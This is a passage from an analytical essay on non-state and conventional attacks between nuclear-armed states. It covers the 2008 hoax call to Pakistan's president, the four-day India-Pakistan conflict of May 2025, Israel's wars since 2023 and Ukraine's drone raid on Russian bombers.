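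Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant facing execution over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. Unnamed investigators told the newspaper that he had called from a jail in Hyderabad, in southern Pakistan, on a smuggled mobile phone with a British SIM card. They said he first rang Mukherjee's office pretending to be Zardari. The operator began checking his identity and told him the minister would call back. Sheikh then rang Zardari and Pakistan's army chief, and tried to reach Rice.

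The army's spokesman did not believe that Sheikh had got through to the army chief, and Newsline's *Omar Saeed Sheikh* describes a first inclination to dismiss the whole story as "an absurd fantasy". But the story explains the most awkward piece of evidence, the Indian number. Dawn quotes the information minister, Sherry Rehman, as saying that caller ID showed an official line at the Indian ministry. The investigators said the ministry had rung Islamabad to check on the man claiming to be Zardari. Pakistani staff would then have had a genuine Indian number in their records and attached it to the wrong call. Indian officials suggested instead that someone had manipulated the caller ID.

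The dates are harder to explain. Dawn reported that intelligence officers raided the jail on the morning of November 29 and found two phones and more than a dozen SIM cards. If so, part of the Pakistani state had strong evidence against a prisoner a week before Rehman insisted that the call came from India. Nobody may have told her, the government may have preferred its first version, or the investigators may have exaggerated how quickly they solved the case.

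### How close the hoax came to working

If Sheikh was the caller and meant to inflame the crisis, as the investigators said, this is the closest known case of a non-state actor trying to set two nuclear powers against each other. Bisaria says Sheikh may have acted partly out of boredom. The caller needed little more than a phone and a plausible manner, but he also depended on an office that skipped its checks and on the Mumbai attack, which had already made an Indian threat believable. Nothing suggests that Sheikh organised the attack, and Dawn could not establish whether anyone had told him to make the calls.

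In the theory of catalytic war, the victim has to strike before it learns the truth. Pakistan armed its aircraft and telephoned Washington, Beijing and the Gulf capitals, but it did not strike before learning that the call was a hoax. A former White House official told Nayak and Krepon that the call "risked having all spin out of control", and Americans worried that Pakistan might attack first to pre-empt an Indian strike. Yet most of the American officials Nayak and Krepon interviewed considered the Mumbai crisis less dangerous than the one in 2001–02. The hoax could have led to nuclear use only if Pakistan had struck India, or alarmed it into striking, and the fighting had then escalated a long way.

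Simple procedures stopped the caller wherever staff followed them. According to CBS News, a senior official in Islamabad would normally take the call and ring Delhi back before connecting the president. The operator in Mukherjee's office did something similar, and American checks kept the caller from reaching Rice. India's behaviour also contradicted the threat. Menon told the American ambassador on November 29 that "no one is mobilising", according to a cable quoted in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, and the United States was independently watching both armies.

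Software can now imitate a particular person's voice in a live conversation, but this would have made little difference to Zardari. He had met Mukherjee that May but had never spoken to him by phone, according to the Indian official in the embassy's cable, so he had little to compare the voice with. A synthetic voice matters more when the listener knows the speaker well, as Rice did. Suppose such a listener gives an unexpected call an even chance of being genuine, and that the real minister sounds right 95 per cent of the time and a human mimic 10 per cent. Hearing the right voice then raises the chance that the call is genuine to 0.90. If software lets the impostor sound right 90 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 0.51, so the voice is nearly worthless as evidence and leaders who still trust it are in danger of being deceived.

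Denials also lose value when voices can be faked. Mukherjee reassured Rice in a call he placed, and an aide who distrusted every familiar voice would have had to verify that call too. Ringing back on a number already on file still works, because imitating a minister's voice does not let an impostor answer the ministry's telephone. But a call-back only confirms who is speaking, and a genuine speaker can also cause alarm. In December 2008 the American senator John McCain, during a visit, gave Pakistani leaders the impression that India intended to act and that Washington could not prevent it. Pakistan responded by sending a threat of immediate retaliation through the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

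### Why India held back

India considered a strike. Bisaria describes a meeting at which Mukherjee asked his advisers what to do. After a silence, Menon suggested firing a cruise missile at Lashkar-e-Taiba's headquarters in Muridke, in Pakistan's Punjab province. Mukherjee looked startled, cleaned his glasses and thanked everyone for coming.

In *Insider account why India didn't attack Pakistan after 26/11*, Menon says that the government concluded it would gain more by not attacking, and that he now agrees. The militants' camps were tin sheds and huts that could easily be rebuilt, and the Muridke buildings stood near hospitals and schools. An attack would have united Pakistanis behind their army and weakened a new civilian government that wanted better relations. Other countries would have stopped asking who had attacked Mumbai and started calling for calm on both sides. India also did not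 want to pay for a war during a global financial crisis.

Nuclear weapons play only a small part in Menon's account. He says ministers discussed Pakistan's likely response and the escalation that could follow, but most of the reasons he gives for India's restraint are practical. Yusuf and Zeb cite analysts who give the nuclear risk more weight, including the political scientist Vipin Narang, who argues that Pakistan's willingness to use nuclear weapons first inhibited India. A former Indian official has an obvious reason not to publicize that, while a former Pakistani official has one to stress it. Even a limited strike would have been dangerous, because Pakistan had chosen military targets in India to hit immediately with conventional weapons if India attacked.

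One White House official thought the length of the siege also helped Washington, since India could not concentrate on retaliation while its commandos were still fighting in the hotels. Rice then flew to New Delhi, and American officials took India's agreement to the visit as a sign that it would not strike while she was there. But India's restraint was conditional. A former American official summarised the message from India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, as "If there's a second one of these, we have to go".

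Menon predicted in 2016 that no Indian government could make the same choice again. That September militants killed 19 soldiers at an army camp in Uri, in Kashmir, and India announced that its special forces had crossed the Line of Control, which divides the territory, to hit militant targets. It had not warned Washington. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened and took foreign diplomats to see the site. The denial also spared it from having to respond. In 2019, after the bombing in Kashmir, India launched an air strike on Balakot, and this time Pakistan hit back. Bisaria believes that a strike in 2008 would have deterred later attacks, but the 2019 Kashmir bombing came less than two and a half years after the 2016 raid, which counts against his view. In a later interview with the Pakistani magazine Herald, Menon warned that a country which relies on military responses becomes predictable,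 and that its opponent "can then make you do what it wants". A militant group that wants India and Pakistan to fight can exploit the same predictability without having to impersonate anyone.

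## India and Pakistan, May 2025: from a militant attack to a four-day conflict

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam, a resort town in Indian-administered Kashmir. Fifteen days later India fired missiles into Pakistan, and the two countries fought for nearly 88 hours. Yusuf and Zeb count this as the sixth military crisis between India and Pakistan since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It is the clearest case so far of escalating retaliation between nuclear powers. The most careful public reconstruction is *Four Days in May* (2025) by the political scientist Christopher Clary, which the Stimson Center published less than three weeks after the ceasefire.

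### Naming Pakistan

Prime Minister Modi cut short a visit to Saudi Arabia and met his advisers at the airport. His national security adviser, Ajit Doval, recalls in Business Today's *'His first question to me was...'* that Modi asked who was responsible and added, "I want it immediately". Doval says the intelligence agencies reached a conclusion "within a very short time".

A little-known group called the Resistance Front had used Telegram to claim responsibility for the attack, then deleted the post and denied involvement (Dutta, 2025, *India holding back on blaming Pakistan for Delhi blast*). India regards the group as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, the Pakistan-based organisation behind the 2008 Mumbai attack. Pakistan denied any part in the killings and accused India of staging a false-flag attack to justify using force.

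When India struck, it had published little evidence of Pakistani involvement, and the gunmen were still at large. The Stimson Center paper cites the former American official Joshua White, who observed that most governments still accepted India's conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants. The Straits Times' *Is India changing its Pakistan playbook?* instead describes world leaders as "at best lukewarm" and says the lack of strong evidence weakened India's case. Pakistan's record is real evidence, but it would have cast suspicion on the government whether or not anyone in it knew of this attack. Indian investigators charged Hafiz Saeed, Lashkar-e-Taiba's founder, in July 2026, fourteen months after the missile strikes, according to Daily Sabah's *Deadly assault in Kashmir marks 1st since 2025 tourist attack* (2026), although a criminal charge requires stronger proof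 than an intelligence assessment.

India first responded with diplomatic and economic measures. On April 23 it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement that divides the region's rivers, and Pakistan replied that diverting the water would be an act of war. Few observers doubted that a military strike would follow. Pakistan used the delay to move people out of likely targets.

### From nine targets to eleven air bases and radar sites

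Shortly after midnight on May 7, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Seven were in or near Kashmir. The other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, were in the heartland of Pakistan's Punjab province, which India had not attacked since the war of 1971. Muridke is the Lashkar-e-Taiba headquarters that Menon had suggested hitting in 2008. India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time. It fired the European SCALP-EG and, judging by the debris, the BrahMos, which it developed with Russia.

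India avoided Pakistani military targets and called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft within hours, although neither side's crewed aircraft appear to have crossed the border. Attacking Pakistan's air defences first would have made the mission safer for Indian pilots and might have prevented some of these losses, but it would also have killed Pakistani soldiers.

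The fighting could have ended that morning, since India had punished Pakistan and Pakistan had inflicted losses in return. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that those losses were not enough to deter another attack. That night, by India's account, Pakistan launched drones and missiles at fifteen places in northern and western India. On the morning of May 8, Indian drones attacked air defence sites in Pakistan, including a radar in Lahore. India described its response as "in the same domain, with the same intensity". The two countries had never before attacked each other with drones.

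Pakistan's military denied sending any drones until the last night of the conflict. Pakistanis who believed the denial saw the Indian drones over Lahore and Karachi as new aggression, and some members of the elite complained privately that their government should already have hit back. Others may have accepted that India was retaliating but still thought an attack on Pakistan's two largest cities was disproportionate.

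Differences in perception like this can drive escalation even when neither side wants it. Suppose, for illustration, that each side matches the strike it thinks it received, and that every strike looks 50 per cent larger to the side that suffers it. The fifth strike would then be 1.5⁴, or about five, times as large as the first, even though both governments could sincerely describe every step as proportionate.

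The conflict peaked after a second night of drones. The table lists events in Indian time, which is half an hour ahead of Pakistan's.

| Indian time, May 9–10 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9:30 pm | US Vice President JD Vance telephones Modi to warn of dramatic escalation |
| Just after midnight | India appears to intercept a missile near Sirsa, 130 km from the border |
| From 1:40 am | By India's account, high-speed missiles attack its air bases in Punjab |
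| About 2:15 am | Pakistan's military spokesman says India has fired six missiles that fell on its own territory |
| About 3:00 am | India hits Nur Khan air base, one of at least eleven sites it attacks that night |
| About 5:30 am | Pakistan's military announces attacks on Indian air bases |
| About 8:00 am | Pakistan's military says the prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority |
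| By 8:30 am | Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 9:15 am | Pakistan's director of military operations rings his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
| About 11:00 am | Pakistan's defence minister says no such meeting is scheduled |
| 3:30 pm | The two directors of military operations agree on a ceasefire |
| 5:25 pm | President Trump announces it |

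Pakistan says it attacked only after India had hit its bases, according to a Reuters reconstruction by Shah, Shahzad and colleagues. India's timeline puts the Pakistani missiles more than an hour earlier. No evidence supports the spokesman's claim about six Indian missiles. The Stimson Center paper suggests that he may have been preparing a pretext for Pakistan's own launches, or that Pakistan had detected signs of the coming Indian attack and misread them. It concludes that neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to strike.

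For the first time, Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India, including the Fatah-I and Fatah-II. The two governments gave incompatible accounts of the results.

| Episode | India's account | Pakistan's account | Independent evidence by late May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes of May 7 | Over 100 terrorists dead, no civilian deaths acknowledged | 40 civilians dead, including 15 children | Large numbers of militants were probably not there |
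| Air battle of May 7 | All pilots safe; at first neither confirmed nor denied losing aircraft | Six Indian jets shot down | Signs of up to four Indian losses |
| Drones, May 7–9 | Several hundred Pakistani attacks, with minimal damage | No drones sent; 48 Indian drones shot down in under a day | Videos of Indian air defences firing on both nights, and Indian drone debris in Pakistan |
| Air bases, May 10 | Eleven Pakistani sites hit; limited damage at four Indian ones | Major damage at 15 Indian air bases | Visible damage at most of the Pakistani bases, and almost none in India |

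Estimates of the death toll range from "more than 70" in Daily Sabah to Clary's "less than 200". More than 50 people died near the Line of Control, where the armies fired mortars and artillery at each other and into villages. The shelling may therefore have killed more people than the missiles that alarmed foreign governments.

### The strike on Nur Khan

Nur Khan air base is in Chaklala, a military district of Rawalpindi close to the capital, Islamabad. The Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning, is in the same district, although its offices are more than a kilometre from the base. India knew that a strike there would suggest a threat to both the capital and the nuclear planning staff. At a briefing the next day, an Indian air marshal named the base, paused, and added, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad."

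A former American official told the New York Times that Pakistan has long feared a strike that would destroy its nuclear command, and Pakistan reportedly saw the attack on Nur Khan as a possible signal that India intended one. The Express Tribune, which relayed the story, also quoted a Pakistani intelligence official who called the strike a red line. Pakistani security officials told The Independent that the strike had made them more concerned about an imminent nuclear confrontation. Indian media reported intercepted messages in which Pakistanis worried that their command systems would be hit next.

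None of these sources is neutral. Pakistani officials benefit if Washington thinks the danger was nuclear, since that brings American pressure on India, and Indian officials benefit if Pakistan appears frightened. But Pakistan's fear is plausible. Some of the missiles India fired on May 10 were BrahMos, which Pakistan believes can carry a nuclear warhead and India says carries only a conventional one. In the earlier calculation about striking first, a raid beside the nuclear planning staff raises D, the extra damage a country expects if it waits. But a higher D matters much less unless leaders also think a nuclear attack is likely, and there is no sign that Pakistan's leaders thought so.

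A rumour also spread online that India had bombed a nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills, near another of the air bases. The Indian Air Force denied it. The evidence for it was false reports of radiation leaks and ambiguous videos, at least one from a different conflict.

### A meeting that officials announced and then denied

The National Command Authority, which Pakistan's prime minister chairs, oversees decisions on nuclear use. News that it would meet was the most open nuclear signal of the conflict, but about three hours later the defence minister said that no meeting had been scheduled. Stimson Center analysis suggests that Pakistan's leaders wanted more time to arrange a ceasefire, and that the announcement may have prompted Rubio's call to Munir. Yusuf and Zeb had interpreted Pakistan's missile tests in 2002 as "noise" meant for Washington, and the same explanation fits here,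 because officials can announce a meeting with little effort and withdraw the announcement before anyone moves a warhead.

On May 8 Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". According to Treene's CNN report, *Vance called Indian prime minister to encourage ceasefire talks*, the United States received "alarming intelligence" the next morning that persuaded him, Rubio and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to get more involved. Officials refused to describe the intelligence. Vance telephoned Modi more than five hours before India hit Nur Khan, so neither that strike nor the announced meeting can explain why the Americans first changed their minds, although some press accounts imply otherwise.

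They may have seen Pakistan preparing its ballistic missiles. Clary doubts that conventional missiles alone would have caused such a change, and says American intelligence may have detected a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. No public evidence confirms this. Trump later said he had prevented "a bad nuclear war", but he was taking credit for the ceasefire when he said it. Clary finds that both countries sent fewer open nuclear signals than in many of their earlier crises.

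The governments also disagree about who asked for the ceasefire. India says that Pakistan's director of military operations proposed it, while Pakistan says India asked first, after the fighting of May 8 and 9, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. India also denies that American mediation produced the agreement. Pakistan's repeated calls on the morning of May 10 support the Indian version of the final hours, but Rubio had been carrying messages between the two sides by then, and intermediaries can garble messages. Rubio announced that the two countries would hold talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site, but India promptly denied having agreed to this.

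### Who believed the fabrications

False reports spread on television as well as social media. Indian news channels reported an attack on Karachi and the fall of Islamabad, neither of which had happened. A video altered from a real press conference appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Bellingcat, a group that investigates online material, found that the video had gained hundreds of thousands of views and that several Indian news outlets had reported the admission as real.

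At least one senior official also believed a fake. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called the Pakistan Air Force the "undisputed king of the skies". Dawn found that the newspaper page was fabricated. The mistake shows that a convincing image can get past a foreign minister's staff, though it could not have affected the fighting because Dar spoke several days after the ceasefire.

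No public evidence connects a fabricated recording or picture to a military decision in those four days. The most suggestive case is an report by an Indian journalist with good government contacts that a Pakistani officer called on the morning of May 10 to raise concerns about an imminent attack on Karachi's port. Indian television had already broadcast false stories about such an attack. However, Indian warships were at sea within reach of Pakistan, which gave Pakistani officers a much better reason to worry.

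Official statements had a clearer effect. Without any forgery, Pakistan's denial of its drone attacks made India's responses look unprovoked and increased the pressure on Pakistani leaders to retaliate.

### A scenario written for 2025

As the fighting stopped, several commentaries, including The News' *No romance in war* (2025), cited a 2019 study in *Science Advances* by Owen Brian Toon and colleagues, mostly climate scientists and nuclear analysts. In the study's nuclear war scenario, set in 2025, militants attack India's parliament and kill many of the country's leaders. India sends its army into Pakistan. Pakistan uses short-range nuclear weapons against the invading troops on its own soil, and the exchange spreads to cities.

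The study assumed that the two countries would have 400 to 500 warheads between them by 2025, and that India would use 100 and Pakistan 150 against urban areas. It estimated 50 million immediate deaths if each warhead had a yield of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and 125 million at 100 kilotons. Smoke from burning cities would cool the planet's surface by 2 to 5°C, recovery would take more than ten years, and famine could kill many more people.

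The actual arsenals were somewhat smaller than the study assumed. Rabia Akhtar, in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, cites estimates of about 180 Indian and 170 Pakistani warheads. Pakistan would have had to use nearly all of its warheads to match the study. This affects the death toll more than the plausibility of the scenario's first steps. Events departed from the scenario at those first steps. The gunmen at Pahalgam left India's government intact, and Indian troops did not invade Pakistan. Pakistan did fire short-range missiles, but with conventional warheads.

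The study calculated the consequences of a war and did not estimate its likelihood, so the crisis does not test its figures. The crisis does suggest that an invasion is no longer India's most likely first response. India mobilised its army in 2001, but in 2025 it could punish Pakistan within hours without taking territory, and taking territory is one of the conditions for nuclear use that Kidwai listed. Using missiles reduced the risk of the invasion in the study's scenario, but it also put air bases and command centres within reach from the start and brought the fighting closer to Pakistan's nuclear command.

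### Control during the crisis, and a higher start to the next one

Clary concludes that both governments tried to calibrate their attacks and mostly succeeded. Their ground forces exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir, their navies manoeuvred without fighting, and both governments accepted a ceasefire although either could have found a reason to continue. They sometimes surprised each other, but neither acted far more violently than it had intended.

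McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from India and Pakistan for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, a report for the British research group BASIC. She found that both sides believed they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first. This confidence encouraged them to take greater risks with conventional weapons. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which a smaller war appears safer when people fear nuclear war less. Her interviewees were looking back on a crisis that had ended well, which may have made it seem more controllable than it was.

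Akhtar is much more pessimistic in the Belfer Center article, arguing that there is "virtually no escalatory buffer" between India and Pakistan because the distances are short, alert levels are high, and Pakistan's nuclear threats cover every level of conflict. The strongest version of this claim is hard to reconcile with May 2025, when India hit eleven military sites in one night and the fighting still stopped that afternoon. But one ceasefire does not show how far the two countries can escalate and still stop, and both armies may now believe they can go further than they used to think.

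The evidence is stronger that the next conflict would start at a higher level of force. India answered the 2016 attack with a raid across the Line of Control, the 2019 bombing with one air strike, and Pahalgam with missiles at nine sites. The Indian analyst Sushant Sareen has asked whether India will next time hit Pakistan's army "in the very first instance", according to Asianet Newsable's *Operation Sindoor establishes India's new doctrine against terror*. India's aircraft losses on May 7 also give its air force a reason to strike Pakistan's military first. If it starts by destroying radars and missile batteries, Pakistani commanders will lose part of their radar coverage in the first minutes of a conflict and will have to guess what is coming next. Even if both governments controlled every later step as well as they did in 2025, the conflict could still become more dangerous than it did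 then.

### India's policy and its practice since

After the ceasefire, Modi announced that India would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the states that sponsor them. Harsh Pant, of the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, considers this an evolution of policy since 2014 rather than a sharp break. In Rediff's *How Operation Sindoor Changed Security Doctrine* (2026), which uses India's name for its strikes, he adds that if deterrence fails, India must be ready to "climb the escalation ladder on its own terms".

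The Indian government has since repeated the threat. In September 2026 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that an attack from Pakistani soil would be an "act of war" (Indian Defense News, *Any Terror Attack From Pakistani Soil*, 2026). In October India told the United Nations that Pakistan's nuclear weapons would not deter it from responding (IANS, *'We will not bow to nuclear blackmail'*, 2026). On the first anniversary of the strikes, the foreign ministry confirmed that the Indus Waters Treaty was still suspended (Hindustan Times, *India warns Pak on Op Sindoor anniversary, says 'right to defend' absolute*, 2026).

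India's responses to actual attacks have been much milder. On November 10, 2025, a car bomb exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi. Early reports put the death toll at 13 or more, while Outlook India's *Red Fort Blast* (2026) counts 11. Preliminary investigations pointed to links with Jaish-e-Mohammed, the Pakistan-based group that India had blamed for the 2019 bombing, but the Indian government largely avoided accusing Pakistan. Ajai Sahni, who runs a research institute on terrorism in New Delhi, told Dutta that the government had "painted itself into a corner". Immediately blaming Pakistan would have committed India to an extreme response under its doctrine.

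Waiting also helped India identify the attackers more accurately. Investigators eventually charged a network of doctors and other professionals and linked it to an offshoot of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. The alleged leader, who died in the explosion, was an Indian doctor from Kashmir. A missile strike on Jaish-e-Mohammed that week might have hit the wrong organisation, in a country whose government had not ordered the attack. India instead made more than 300 arrests over the following year.

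India's response to smaller attacks in Kashmir in 2026 was similar. After a gunman killed a police officer in July, security forces detained over 1,000 people and demolished the family homes of two suspects, according to Outlook India's *J&K Terror Timeline* (2026). Gunmen killed two migrant labourers about ten days later. On November 11, attackers on a motorcycle wounded paramilitary police at a checkpoint in Kulgam district. Outlook India's *Kulgam CRPF Attack* (2026) reports that investigators questioned more than 500 people about a suspected Lashkar-e-Taiba network. Indian forces then killed a Lashkar-e-Taiba commander inside Kashmir whom they held responsible, according to IANS's *Kulgam operation showcases India's firm yet measured approach to counter-terrorism* (2026).

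In practice, India does not treat every attack as an act of war. The attacks that led to military strikes in 2016, 2019 and 2025 each killed at least 19 people. The attacks since then that led only to arrests and police operations each killed 13 or fewer. India may have an unwritten threshold for deaths, although its relations with Washington and the evidence against Pakistan also differed from case to case. Tilak Devasher, a former member of India's National Security Advisory Board, has said that a country which calls terrorism an act of war "cannot back down". India has backed down several times by declining to name Pakistan, but that would be much harder after another massacre on the scale of Pahalgam.

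## Armed groups with missiles and drones: Israel since 2023 and the raid on Russia's bombers

India has to reckon with Pakistan's nuclear weapons each time it retaliates for a militant attack, but Iran, the main sponsor of the groups that attack Israel, has no nuclear weapons. Most analysts believe Israel has about 90 warheads, with aircraft, land-based missiles and perhaps submarines to carry them. Since October 2023, three armed groups have fired thousands of rockets, missiles and drones at Israel. If very large attacks by non-state actors tended to bring a nuclear reply, Israel would probably have made one.

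### Three armed groups and one sponsor

The worst attack came first, on October 7, 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, fired at least 3,000 rockets while several thousand gunmen broke through the border fence. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Relative to population, the death toll was about twelve times that of September 11. Hezbollah, in Lebanon, began firing the next day, and the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, joined later that month.

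| Group | Main weapons | Supply | Most serious hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamas | Short-range rockets, small drones | Mostly made in Gaza, with Iranian money and expertise | The attack of October 7 |
| Hezbollah | At least 120,000 rockets and missiles by pre-war estimates, and attack drones | Iran, largely through Syria | A rocket killed 12 children and teenagers in the Golan Heights in July 2024, and a drone killed four soldiers at a training base that October |
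| Houthis | Long-range ballistic missiles and drones | Iran | A drone killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024, and a missile landed beside the country's main airport in May 2025 |

Rocket fire became routine. Long War Journal's *IDF reports 6 Israeli soldiers killed in Lebanon* (2024) counts 55 projectiles from Hezbollah on November 12, 2024, and about 40 more rockets and drones the following afternoon. Militias in Iraq also sent drones, which the Israeli military usually described as "launched from the east" without confirming the country. Still, the military rarely had trouble identifying its attackers, because the groups claimed responsibility for most of what they fired and sometimes claimed to have fired more than they had.

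The New York Times reported in December 2023, after studying satellite images, that a rocket probably fired by Hamas on October 7 had hit a base in central Israel where experts believe many of the country's nuclear-capable missiles are kept. The rocket started a fire that approached missile storage buildings. Its crew may not have known how sensitive the site was. The warheads were probably somewhere else, and there is no public sign that Israeli leaders feared for their deterrent. Israel had no nuclear-armed enemy waiting to exploit the damage. A similar fire at a Pakistani missile base during a standoff with India would be far more alarming.

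Four weeks after the attack, a radio interviewer asked Israel's heritage minister, Amichai Eliyahu, about dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza, and he said it was one of the possibilities. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the remark detached from reality and suspended him from cabinet meetings. Eliyahu, who belonged to a far-right party and had no seat in the war cabinet, said he had been speaking metaphorically, and he kept his post. Arab governments condemned him, and Russia's foreign ministry said the remark raised many questions, since Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons. Nothing suggests that the remark reflected a real plan, and a nuclear explosion in Gaza would have killed the hostages and endangered Israeli towns a few kilometres away.

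### From the groups to Iran

Israel instead used conventional force on a very large scale. Its offensive in Gaza had killed more than 67,000 Palestinians by the ceasefire of October 2025, according to the territory's health ministry. In Lebanon, it killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in September 2024, and the group's chief of staff, Haitham Ali Tabatabai, a year after a ceasefire there. Long War Journal's *Israeli operations in Lebanon against Hezbollah* (2025) reports that Israeli officials had by then concluded that their strikes were too weak to stop Hezbollah from rebuilding.

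The fighting also spread to Iran, the armed groups' sponsor. Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, after an Israeli strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus, and about 180 ballistic missiles that October. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders in June 2025. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran. Hezbollah and Iran then fired coordinated barrages at Israeli cities, according to Ynet's *Hezbollah, Iran continue launching coordinated barrages on northern, central Israel*. An April ceasefire between the United States and Iran did not cover Lebanon, where a separate one took effect in June.

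None of these ceasefires has fully held. In November 2026 Israeli aircraft hit a site in eastern Lebanon where the military said Hezbollah was restoring missile production (UNN, *Israeli strikes on Lebanon, a missile attack on Riyadh*, 2026). *Gaza, Lebanon face new Israeli strikes as Iran-U.S. mediation continues* (The Arab American News, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted American positions in Bahrain, and that Netanyahu was pressing President Trump to resume strikes on Iran. The Houthis were by then exchanging attacks with Saudi Arabia, and one of their drones injured 11 people at the headquarters of the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Saudi Arabia has no nuclear weapons, but it signed a mutual defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025.

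Israel's retaliation therefore grew from attacks on a militant group into a direct war with the group's sponsor in less than three years, well beyond anything India and Pakistan have done since 1998. Israel could do this without risking nuclear retaliation because Iran had no nuclear weapons. If Iran had owned even a few, Israel might have held back, as India did in 2008, or fought the same war at much greater risk. The comparison with India and Pakistan is imperfect because preventing an Iranian bomb was a main reason for the Israeli attacks.

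Israel's experience is fairly strong evidence that attacks of this kind do not lead to a nuclear reply. Israel suffered a massacre and then years of bombardment. Its leaders knew who the enemy was, had targets to strike and had no nuclear opponent to fear, yet they still found conventional weapons sufficient. But after the first days none of the groups threatened to overrun the country, so we cannot infer from this case what Israel would do if one of them could.

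### The raid on Russia's bombers

Israel began its June 2025 attack on Iran partly with drones that it had smuggled into the country. Twelve days earlier, Ukraine had used the same method against Russia's nuclear forces. On June 1, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small explosive drones from trucks inside Russia in an operation it called Spiderweb. The targets were long-range bombers, some of them designed to carry nuclear cruise missiles. Drones of this type, which are adapted from racing quadcopters, typically cost less than $500 to assemble, according to *Moving Targets*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

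The two governments disagreed about the damage, and outside estimates fall between them.

| Source of estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian officials | 41 | At least 13 |
| US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Janes, a defence intelligence company | 14, and possibly 8 more | 12 |
| Russian officials | An unstated number | None |

The most careful public count is Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which matched video of the attack to satellite images from before and after. It confirmed the destruction of seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium-range bombers and a cargo aircraft. The American figures come from The Moscow Times' *Russia to repair damaged bombers, deputy foreign minister says* (2025). In the same article, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, insists that the aircraft were only damaged and would fly again. *Russian nuclear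 weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) also counts eleven bombers destroyed.

President Volodymyr Zelensky said the raid had damaged or destroyed 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile bombers. The eleven confirmed losses are about 9 per cent of the 126 bombers listed in *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The practical loss was probably greater, because many of the 126 were unlikely to be fit to fly, while some of the aircraft that burned had fuel aboard, which suggests they could fly. Neither type of bomber lost is still in production.

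### Why Russia did not reply with a nuclear weapon

CSIS thinks the raid met the condition in Russia's doctrine on attacks that disrupt its nuclear forces. Two days after the raid, Keith Kellogg, the American envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking a country's nuclear triad (its land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers) raised the risk because nobody could be sure how that country would react (The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine strike on Russian bombers could escalate war, Kellogg says*).

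Russia responded with conventional weapons. On the night of June 5, it fired missiles and drones at Ukrainian factories, design bureaus and military sites, and its defence ministry called the strikes a response to Ukraine's "terrorist acts", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia claims nighttime strikes on Ukraine were retaliation for Operation Spider's Web* (2025). CSIS found no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture.

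The most convincing explanation is that Russia could still retaliate against anyone. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads: 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and about 200 at bomber bases. If Ukraine had destroyed every bomber, Russia could still have delivered 89 per cent of these warheads. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* adds that Russia probably never expected its bombers to survive a nuclear war, since they are parked in the open, take a long time to launch and need hours to reach their targets. Russia relies on submarines and mobile missiles to retaliate.

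Maxim Starchak, an expert on Russian nuclear policy, points out that the bombers had also spent years firing conventional missiles, first at Syria and then at Ukraine. In Starchak (2025), *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, he concludes that this made them legitimate targets for Kyiv, and that Russian nuclear doctrine is really directed at the United States.

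Ryabkov's denial also helped, because a government that says it lost nothing important has no reason to invoke a clause about disrupted nuclear forces. Similarly, Pakistan did not have to respond to the Indian raid in 2016 because it denied that the raid had happened.

An Atlantic Council analysis concludes from the raid that attacks are unlikely to cause a major nuclear exchange unless they threaten a large part of an arsenal. One raid is weak evidence for so broad a rule, and Russia's earlier behaviour suggests that Western involvement also matters. CSIS notes that Moscow reacted quietly when Ukraine destroyed bombers with its own drones in 2023. It reacted much more sharply when it believed the West was involved. After Ukraine struck Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, Ryabkov blamed Washington and threatened an "asymmetrical" response. After Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia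 that November, Russia launched a nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine.

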